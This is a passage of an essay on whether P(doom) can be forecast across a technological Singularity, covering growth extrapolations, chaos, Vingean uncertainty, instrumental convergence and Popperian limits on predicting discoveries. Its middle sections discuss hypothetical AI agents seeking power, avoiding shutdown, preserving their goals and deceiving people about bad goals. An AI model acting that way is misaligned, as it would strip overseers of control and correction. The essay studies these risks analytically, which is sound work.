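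Hanson's final abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Holden Karnofsky finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but he conceded in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern. The pattern is also hard to use for estimating P(doom), because Hanson's sample contains two changes in the human economy and measures how fast output grew afterwards. Humanity survived both changes, but people remained the most capable agents through both, and after a Singularity they would not be.

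### Curves that reach infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, dispensed with separate regimes. They fitted a single formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. They reasoned that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population would better overcome the hazards that limit its growth. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining until 2026.87. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes about 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years, so the population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

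They gave this date a margin of error of 5.5 years. They thought the extrapolation was modest because the rule had held for about a hundred generations and several technological revolutions. The margin shows how precisely the data determine the date if the formula is right, but it doesn't include the chance that the formula stops applying. The table compares the formula's values with approximate actual populations, in billions.

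| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that population was still above the formula's prediction, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found the same for 1994. But the process had already changed in a way the totals did not show. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) notes that the growth rate peaked in 1970. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about half that. Population matched the formula only because it had previously been above it. A forecaster could have noticed the change decades earlier by watching the growth rate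 instead of the total.

When 13 November 2026 came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the error to the formula's lack of a limit on resources. That is a sensible criticism of the equation, but resource limits probably don't explain why growth slowed, because birth rates fell even in countries with plenty of food. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed reducing the average family to just over two children, so they did not think the curve was inevitable.

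Researchers disagree about what an infinity in such an equation means. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) argues that near-infinite AI development would bring a transition after which forecasting is impossible. Johansen and Sornette dated the infinity in their fit to 2052, give or take ten years, and took it as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto attributed the infinity to treating growth as continuous for mathematical convenience. People and inventions come in whole numbers, and a model that moves in discrete steps never reaches infinity at a finite date.

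For example, suppose a population of 20 billion grows each year by its square divided by 200 billion. In the continuous version, the population becomes infinite after ten years. In yearly steps, it goes from 20 to 22 to 24.4 billion, reaches about 123 billion in the tenth year and keeps growing. The population now stays finite, but the forecast is hardly any better. Bellina and colleagues therefore show that the equation's failure at a certain date is not a fact about the world, but their discrete model may fail as well.

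On the day the 1960 population formula broke down, demographers could still forecast the next year's population closely by counting births and deaths by age. The formula's infinity does show that the trend cannot continue indefinitely, so either growth slows or something else changes.

Roodman took that possibility seriously and built a model in which growth is partly random. He used estimates of world product since 10,000 BC. Informally,

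growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + a random shock

where s sets the scale of the feedback from output to growth and δ stands for outside influences such as depreciation. If B were zero, the first term would be constant and growth would not accelerate. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 per cent. The randomness could in principle have allowed histories without an infinity. In the fitted model, however, the chance of avoiding one forever is about 10^−69, and the median date for it is 2047.

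The model's 10^−69 probability of avoiding infinite output is unsuitable as a credence because it assumes that the model stays true for all time, and physics guarantees that it will not. Someone who gives the model a 20 per cent chance of describing the next few decades gets roughly a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth from it, and the rest of her forecast must come from other models. The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Most of the historical observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where only a fifth would lie if the predicted spread were right. The historical data are smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because the ancient figures are themselves smooth reconstructions. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that "the data are so bad" that the mathematics may not give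 more insight than a verbal debate.

Roodman did not expect infinite output. He suggested that output may greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system may collapse because growth has destroyed something it needs, such as natural resources. He concluded from the model that the world economy is less stable over the long run than the past two centuries suggest. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also implies a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, which people can check before 2047.

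In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that claims of such rapid, sustained growth start with a low prior and need far better evidence. He is writing about machine intelligence, not world product, but his argument applies to any curve of this shape. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Under ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. A steep trend today is not enough evidence that such growth will continue, as population showed.

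He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies put vastly more money and labour into that research.

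Roodman's model contains a partial answer. If greater output pays for more research, growth can accelerate even while each unit of research achieves less. That feedback weakened when richer populations stopped having more children, but it could return if an economy can build machines that do research. Thorstad's evidence comes from human research, so he too assumes that a pattern will hold for machines. But he rightly puts the burden of proof on those who predict a Singularity. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is evidence of acceleration, but growth through several powers of ten is a much larger claim. Thorstad's conclusion that a Singularity is improbable is itself a forecast, and accepting it narrows the range for P(doom).

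### When the measurements run out

A forecaster may also become unable to measure a process reliably before the process changes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours.

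This is a limit of the test. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results cannot show whether its true level is 20 hours or 200. The reading still rules out anything much lower, and METR could extend the scale with longer tasks, although timing people on month-long tasks takes months. A change-point model that relied on this measure would have trouble detecting a sharp speed-up beyond 16 hours, because the readings would look much the same without one. The measure has therefore failed before any Singularity, because the test lacks longer tasks and not because minds have passed beyond human understanding.

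### Chaos and prediction

Prediction can also fail when the rule stays the same and everyone knows it. AI Impacts, a research group, worked through an idealised game of pinball in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide. A small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves a disk, so the error is at least five times as large when the ball reaches the next one. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a disk entirely. More intelligence would not help, since quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can set the starting position. Even without that limit, setting the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

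This kind of unpredictability, which physicists call chaos, applies to individual paths. Suppose that on a table half of the balls still in play escape at each bounce. Nobody could predict which balls will last ten bounces, but about one in a thousand will, and a player could bet on that figure. Similarly, meteorologists cannot forecast the weather in Rome on a given day ten years ahead, but they know that July will be hotter than January. P(doom) is the probability of one of two broad outcomes, whichever path leads to it. The future is chaotic, but that alone does not show that doom has no usable probability.

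The figure of one in a thousand depends on the disks staying where they are. If someone moves them, the old frequencies no longer apply, and the forecaster again needs a prior over new arrangements. Skill also matters. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp they can hit reliably, rather than trying to predict the chaotic part of the table. A capable agent that wants a particular result has a similar reason to avoid chaos where it can, so the outcome may depend less on chance than on the agent's goal.

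## Predicting agents more intelligent than the forecaster

If the future depends on an agent's goal more than on chance, a forecaster has to predict the agent, and after a Singularity the most important agents would be more intelligent than she is. The strong event-horizon claim, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue, is that she cannot do this. Spelled out, the argument for it has four steps:

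1. Anyone who could predict every move of a superior player could play equally well by copying those moves.
2. A weaker player cannot play that well.
3. Therefore a weaker player cannot predict every move of a superior one.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the future once superhuman minds decide what happens.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accepts step 3 for any field too complicated for perfect play. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can outthink them there. The principle is about what a person can predict in time and without a machine's help. A reader of that page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but the game would be over long before the person finished.

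The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, so they would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

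The proof shows at most that a person will mispredict some decisions, not how many or whether they matter, because someone can correctly predict some of a champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture, without being a champion. Yampolskiy uses "unpredictability" to mean only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if they know its goals, and he grants that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also concludes that nobody can ever make AI completely safe, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone, because people can be sure of some limits on a system's behavior without predicting its specific actions. For example, a spectator who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will move its bishops diagonally.

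### Unpredictable moves and a predictable win

In two 2008 essays, Yudkowsky disputes the inference from step 3 to step 4. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, and he can only guess that either player will choose the best move he can find himself. He therefore makes the same prediction for both, yet he expects Kasparov to win. Likewise, a passenger whose friend is driving through a strange city may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction but still be confident of reaching the airport.

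The other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, describes a "weird balance" in which a forecaster cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can predict some of their results. This state is known as Vingean uncertainty.

A spectator can even have the same probabilities for two players' next moves and expect opposite results. Suppose she watches a champion play a strong opponent and sees four plausible moves, A, B, C and D. She is sure that the champion will find the best one, but she doesn't know which it is. Her credences that each move is best are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so these are also her probabilities for the champion's next move. At the next table, a second player has reached the same position against an equally strong opponent. He chooses his move by drawing from a bag of ten slips, four marked A, three B, two C and one D, so the spectator's probabilities for his next move are the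 same as for the champion's.

The difference is in how likely each player's move is to be the best one. For the champion, that probability is 1. The second player finds the best move only if his slip happens to match it:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If the second player faces ten positions like this one, his chance of finding the best move every time is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A strong opponent will exploit his mistakes. A surprising move is also evidence about which move is best only when the champion plays it. If the champion plays D, the spectator's credence that D is best rises from 0.1 to 1, but if the second player draws D, it stays at 0.1.

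The spectator knows that the champion wants to win and has usually succeeded, so she expects the champion's moves to be good. A list of probabilities for the moves leaves out this connection between the champion's moves and good moves. Knowing it helps her only because she cannot calculate the best move herself. If she could, she would know the champion's move in advance and learn nothing from seeing it. Real champions sometimes make mistakes, but the contrast remains as long as their other moves are much better than their mistakes.

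One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that anyone can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom. But someone who knows the probabilities of the individual bounces can work out where the ball will end up, whereas knowing the probabilities of the chess champion's moves isn't enough to work out who will win. Another reader's example, a thermostat set to 20°C, is a closer analogy. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C because the thermostat responds to changes in temperature. The forecast fails if the heater is too weak for the weather.

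*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why people struggle to describe concretely how a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. The lack of a detailed story is therefore weak evidence that there is no danger. But someone who predicts a golden age could excuse a lack of detail in the same way. Anyone who predicts either outcome needs to show that they know what the system would want.

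### Goal, competence and rules

The passenger's forecast depends on knowing that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The equivalent facts are easy to find in chess, where players want to win, ratings measure their skill, and the rules define the legal moves. A forecaster would know much less about a superhuman agent.

People can misjudge competence even in board games. After the Go program AlphaGo won the first two games of its 2016 match against a top professional, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested that a superhuman player might seem to human experts to be in an even game and still win. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game in a way that he conceded at least partly invalidated his article.

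Winning takes resources as well as intelligence. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". AlphaZero, it argues, would almost certainly beat all the world's grandmasters working together. But a competent amateur can often beat Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, if Stockfish starts without its queen. A forecaster who knows that a machine is trying to take control therefore also needs to know what resources it has.

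Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in her mind. A chess program is uncontainable to a novice only within the game, because she knows it won't upset the pieces. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent human, unless it can turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Uncontainability is strong when the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even if she saw it. Someone from the eleventh century might understand how to cool a house with river water, but he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it.

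Some predictions are much more vulnerable than others to options the forecaster has not thought of. If she knows that a capable agent wants a result, further options can only make that result more likely, but if her forecast depends on the agent being unable to do something, any of them could prove her wrong. Someone in the eleventh century could reasonably predict that people with more knowledge would keep their houses cool, but not that they would need a river to do it. For the same reason, a prediction that people could always switch off a superhuman system is less reliable than a prediction that the system would get what it wanted.

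The goal is the hardest of these things to know. In a comment on Vinge's essay, which Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligences would shape the world to suit their values. To predict the outcome, people would need to work out which values the creators of the first superintelligence were likely to have. A forecaster who cannot settle on one goal can average over the candidates. As before, D is doom and S is a Singularity this century:

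P(D | S) = the sum over goals g of P(D | g, S) × P(g | S)

Suppose a forecaster divides an agent's possible goals into those that include human survival and those that are indifferent to it. She puts the chance of doom at 0.05 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. Her P(D | S) is then 0.115 if her credence in an indifferent goal is 0.1, and 0.635 if that credence is 0.9. The outcome depends more on the agent's goal when the agent is more competent. If the agent almost always got its way, the two chances of doom might be close to 0 and 1, and P(D | S) would then be close to her credence in an indifferent goal.

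Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that people cannot rely on a system's goal to predict what it will do. If a goal is just a summary of behaviour, so that saying rabbits desire carrots means only that they tend to eat them, nobody can know the goal without already knowing the behaviour. If the system acquires its goal in training, its developers may not know what that goal is. For example, a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may actually want the ground to be red, and start painting everything once it gets red paint. Developers would know a goal that they had written directly into the system, but the most promising AI systems have no such goal.

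The charge of circularity is too strong. People often infer goals from past behaviour and use them to predict new behaviour, as when they expect Kasparov to try to win his next game. The robot example is a better objection, because finding the square in the maze fits both goals equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so further successes in the same maze would not help a forecaster distinguish the goals.

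### Whether different goals lead to the same steps

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. If this is right, a forecaster can predict those steps without knowing the goal. Even Yampolskiy thinks that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it has been destroyed. Money, energy and computing power also help with most goals. An agent also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, since a machine that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. This last step could partly answer Good's worry about machines designed by other machines, because the first machine would have a reason to give its successors the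 same goal.

Tarsney, a philosopher, tests the idea on a "random agent", whose goal is completely unknown to the forecaster. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order. Suppose this agent must choose between a position from which it can bring about X or Y and another from which it can bring about X, Y or Z. If it values no two outcomes equally, there is a one in three chance that it likes Z best and takes the larger set. Otherwise the two positions are equally good, and it chooses at random. The probability that it takes the larger set is therefore

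1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

This tendency hardly justifies confident prediction. But Tarsney proves that the random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 if that position improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, as having more money or computing power might.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that the options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let them achieve almost any goal. If a Singularity gave some agent that chance, its pursuit of power might be easier to predict than that of weaker agents today.

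Critics reply that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that instrumental convergence supports a forecast of doom only if it means that a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

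Thorstad also criticises a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room with several possible states or shut down permanently, and each state carries a reward. The theorem shows that, of all the ways to rearrange these rewards among the states, at least as many favour the room as favour shutdown, because the room has more places where a high reward could fall. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there, so people could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Someone could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as roughly the same, but this abandons the counting of states on which the conclusion about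 shutdown depended.

The forecaster's underlying problem is choosing a prior over goals. Counting arrangements gives a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely, and developers do not choose goals at random, so she needs to know which goals training tends to produce. Thorstad suspects that advanced systems will understand human morality too well to make the crudest mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent with real power would do. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent with bad goals might have a reason to deceive people about them.

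*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume an intelligent agent has one overriding goal. People pursue different and even conflicting aims in different situations, and language models also adapt to context. This weakens the forecast that a machine will seek power, but it doesn't support a forecast that the machine will be safe, because aims that change with the situation are harder to predict.

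*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) raises the further criticism that agents with different goals may also choose different intermediate steps. It argues that such criticisms leave the safety concern in place but change what experiments need to show. In the study, one AI model grades another's written answers for signs of convergent reasoning. These answers are only indirect evidence of what a system would do with real resources.

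### Whether intelligence rules out prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that intelligence and predictability conflict in principle. They assume that no intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before deliberating. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

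They find the assumption intuitively plausible but offer no proof of it. It concerns certainty, whereas a P(doom) requires only a probability for a broad class of outcomes. A person may not know whether she will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but she can be almost certain that she won't decide to eat the tablecloth. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that coarser predictions are sometimes possible even for physical processes whose details nobody can predict without simulating every step.

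A more rigorous result, by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), shows that no algorithm can decide for every program and every input whether running the program is safe. Someone could write a program that harms people only if some other computation stops. Deciding whether that program is safe would require deciding whether the computation stops, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no algorithm can always do this. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the result's main weakness. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can identify every program that works as a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators.

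If a less intelligent agent could never predict what a more intelligent one will achieve, AI systems would face this problem too when they designed smarter successors. Arbital points out that an agent must approve a smarter successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Anyone who thinks such predictions are impossible should therefore also doubt that each generation of machines could reliably pass its goals to the next.

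Premise 2 of the model-failure argument, that present models fail past a Singularity, is therefore true of models that predict a superhuman agent's actions step by step. It is not true of models that predict the result from the agent's goal, abilities and resources, although a forecaster may know too little about these to get a narrow range. If she accepts the chances of 0.05 and 0.7 but knows nothing about the goal, P(D | S) can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7. With a 0.3 probability of a Singularity and a 0.02 chance of doom without one, her P(doom) is then between 0.029 and 0.224, compared with 0.014 to 0.314 if she knows nothing about the aftermath. Evidence about which goals training produces could narrow the range further, but even the current range depends on her estimates of what a superhuman agent could do.

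## Discoveries and possibilities nobody has thought of

What a superhuman agent could do depends partly on what it discovers. Someone in 1900 who listed the ways a war could destroy a city would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered fission yet. A forecaster today can assume that her list is also incomplete, but she can't say what is missing. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper conclude that nobody can predict a future that depends on such discoveries. In Bayesian theory, the problem is that the forecaster's hypothesis space leaves out some possibilities.

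### Popper's argument

Popper attacked what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences should aim to predict the course of history and can do so by finding its laws, patterns or trends. One of his main targets was Marxism, which treated the arrival of communism as inevitable. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes at length, Popper claimed to have refuted historicism by logic alone. The core of his argument is short:

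1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

It follows, according to Popper, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few people would deny premise 1, so the argument depends on premise 2. Popper defends it briefly by saying that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would have belonged to 1957 and would not have been a future discovery.

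Popper published a longer proof in 1982 and credited Alan Turing with the technique. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to predict its next result, a predictor would have to do the work that produces the result, so it would finish too late. Popper extended the proof to whole societies of predictors. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

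Both versions are about the content of future knowledge, and neither mentions probabilities. Popper also said that his argument left room for many social predictions. Economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. He ruled out predictions of historical events only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them. That extent varies, so someone has to judge it in each case.

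The argument applies equally to forecasts that don't involve a Singularity, such as those of nuclear war or next century's energy supply. But a Singularity would make the problem more urgent. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, a ten-year forecast would depend on as much unknown knowledge as a hundred-year forecast does at the present pace.

### Laws and trends

Masrani uses Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a strong version, on which effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Acting on this view requires some idea of how present actions change the chance of events such as extinction, which Masrani thinks nobody can have.

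He relies on Popper's distinction between laws and trends. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. A child who is one foot tall on her first birthday and two feet tall on her second will not be fifty feet tall on her fiftieth. Popper thought the central mistake of historicists was to treat trends as laws because they couldn't imagine the conditions changing. The 1960 formula that predicted an infinite population in November 2026 is an example of treating a trend as a law.

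Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that climate policy faces the same problem. The harm from warming by 2100 depends on future batteries and solar cells, on whether engineers learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, and on what governments decide. He argued that since people can still plan sensibly for climate change, AI forecasts differ from climate forecasts only in degree. Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, whereas AI forecasts rest on trends.

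Masrani is right about the physics, but physical laws only let us estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Forecasting the temperature in 2100 also requires estimating emissions, which depend on future knowledge. Climate scientists usually publish separate projections for different emissions paths, which are conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed. A forecaster can make conditional predictions about AI too, such as the chance of doom if a superhuman agent is indifferent to human survival. However, physics links emissions to temperature far more closely than any theory links an AI system's goals to human survival. Daniel is right that this difference, though large, is one of degree.

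Masrani denies that all predictions are equally bad, and calls the prediction that people will build artificial general intelligence within 50 years completely nonsensical. But if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that it won't lead to artificial general intelligence in that time. Popper's argument therefore counts against a P(doom) of zero as much as against a high one.

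### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, accepts many forecasts but not ones like P(doom). In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which don't. A good explanation is hard to change without losing its ability to explain the facts. Deutsch gives an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that there must be, because the southern seas had more icebergs, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land.

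Deutsch's main example of an impossible forecast is the future of energy as seen from 1900. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could supply power. Even someone who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. They could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it. Knowing about one discovery is therefore not enough to predict its effects, which also depend on later ideas, including moral and political ones.

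Zender quotes Deutsch's most sweeping statement of this view, which is that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge is going to affect it significantly. The claim about probability goes beyond Popper's argument, and it matters here because P(doom) is a probability. Deutsch applies the principle to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Deutsch would not use such a figure to set priorities. He accepts calculations of the chance that an asteroid-belt object will hit the Earth, because good explanations of asteroids support them, but he says nobody can estimate the chance for objects from much farther away.

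The nuclear example shows that a confident forecast can be wrong for reasons nobody could have known, but not that every probability would have been equally bad. The nineteenth century had brought electric generators and an oil industry, so a cautious forecaster in 1900 had good reason to allow for another major source of energy in the twentieth, even without knowing what it would be.

Deutsch makes rough forecasts of this kind himself. He says that people might one day learn to move Mars, so even its orbit could depend on future knowledge, but that this would take extreme changes in the human condition. He expects human knowledge to affect the atmosphere more and more. This implies that astronomers' forecasts for Mars are safer than atmospheric forecasts that ignore human influence. He also praises a book that argued that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984, even though the country's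 fate depended heavily on what its leaders and citizens came to believe. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, but Deutsch thinks the book had explained why it could not last.

Nick Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black one would destroy civilisation. Deutsch answers that every harmless ball reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, helps protect people from unknown dangers, so he wants people to draw faster. This is a claim about how knowledge nobody has yet will affect the survival of civilisation. In support, he points out that a little more knowledge would have saved many past civilisations and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed one. The second point is weak evidence, since before 1945 nobody knew how to build a weapon that might have destroyed one. But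 if Deutsch can argue about the general effects of future discoveries, so can people who expect worse effects.

A Popperian could reply that Deutsch offers an explanation for others to criticise, without attaching a number to it. In the interview he says it is rational to act on what looks true, not on what might be true. That rule works well when every rival explanation has clearly failed, but it is less helpful when two explanations have survived criticism and one of them predicts a disaster. Suppose an engineer's best explanation of a crack in a bridge implies that it is harmless, but she can't rule out a second explanation, which implies that the bridge will collapse. She should still close the bridge or inspect it further. To decide how much delay is worthwhile, she has to give some weight to the second explanation.

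### Betting on discoveries

Some critics of long-run forecasting cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 that turned out to have a gap. He spent about a year trying to repair it and was close to giving up when, on 19 September 1994, he suddenly saw how. The critics infer that nobody can estimate how far away a discovery is, since the person who knew most about the problem was wrong just before he solved it. They contrast this with Russian roulette, where the players know the number of chambers and bullets.

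Nobody could have predicted the day Wiles would succeed, but a forecaster could have given each day a probability. Suppose that every morning for a year a colleague had given him a 1 in 365 chance of success that day. She would have been surprised on 19 September, but her credences would have fitted the year's record of one success quite well. The critics can reply that the number relies on hindsight, since in 1993 nobody knew whether the repair would take a month or a year, or whether it would ever work. A daily chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 3,000 might have seemed just as reasonable. No single value stood out, but the range had limits, because a daily chance of 1 in 2 would have looked absurd within a fortnight.

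Masrani argues in *Probabilities Without Measurements* that probability calculations always need a set of measurements and that Bayesians replace missing data with beliefs. A bet about fusion power tests whether such beliefs must be arbitrary. A person can bet either way on whether anyone will be operating a commercially viable fusion plant by 2030, and both bets pay 100 to 1. Someone with no idea how likely such a plant is should not care which side she takes. Yet most people would strongly prefer one side and could give reasons, such as how long large power stations take to build.

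One critic who used the Wiles example replied that he would take the bet, but that his preference would reveal only a feeling and nothing about the science. That would be true if the preference were based on nothing, but it can draw on construction times and the results of experimental reactors, which are facts that people can get wrong. The bet is limited, though, because preferring one side shows only whether a person puts the chance above or below one half. Learning more would require changing the odds until she switched sides. She might switch at about the same odds each time for fusion by 2030, but at different odds from day to day for what happens after a Singularity.

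The critics reply, more convincingly, that a fusion plant mostly needs engineering based on physics people already know. They say the same about famous successes in forecasting. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a novel written in 1913, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nobody could have made either forecast in 1839, because both relied on later discoveries, including radioactivity in Wells's case and the neutron in Szilard's.

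The claim that nobody can foresee discoveries has a good deal of truth in it, because forecasts usually get worse as they depend on more unknown discoveries. But if critics call a step "engineering" whenever someone foresees it, and a "discovery" only when nobody does, the claim is true by definition. It then doesn't help anyone decide whether controlling a superhuman system will take a discovery or only engineering.

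People can also know what kind of discovery to expect without knowing its content. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several unknown elements, and chemists found the first of them, gallium, four years later. The critics answer that the real discovery was the periodic pattern, which Mendeleev already had. But a physicist today might have no idea how to unite quantum mechanics and general relativity and still expect someone to do it. Similarly, a forecaster can't describe a reliable method for controlling superhuman AI without already having it, but she can ask how long researchers have worked on the problem and what progress they have made. The answers are evidence, though they may support only a rough credence that someone will find such a method in time.

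### Small worlds and unawareness

Bayesian theory has its own version of Popper's problem, because a forecaster can divide her credence only among possibilities she has listed. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, discussed this in 1954. One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. For this decision, the cook needs to consider only two possibilities, that the egg is good or that it is rotten.

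Savage called such a simplified picture a small world. Each of its possibilities covers many more detailed ones, so "the egg is good" includes cases in which it rains and cases in which it doesn't. He compared planning over every detailed possibility to the proverb "look before you leap". He thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life that way, and believed nobody could plan even a picnic that way. The economist Ken Binmore, whose argument Walker summarises in the interview, concludes that Bayesian decision theory makes sense only in small worlds, not in large ones such as the economy.

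A small world is harmless unless it leaves out a detail that would change the decision, such as a crack in the bowl. People who play a card game without knowing the rules have a more serious problem. They could assign probabilities to whatever they think might happen next, but they would do better to ask how the game is played.

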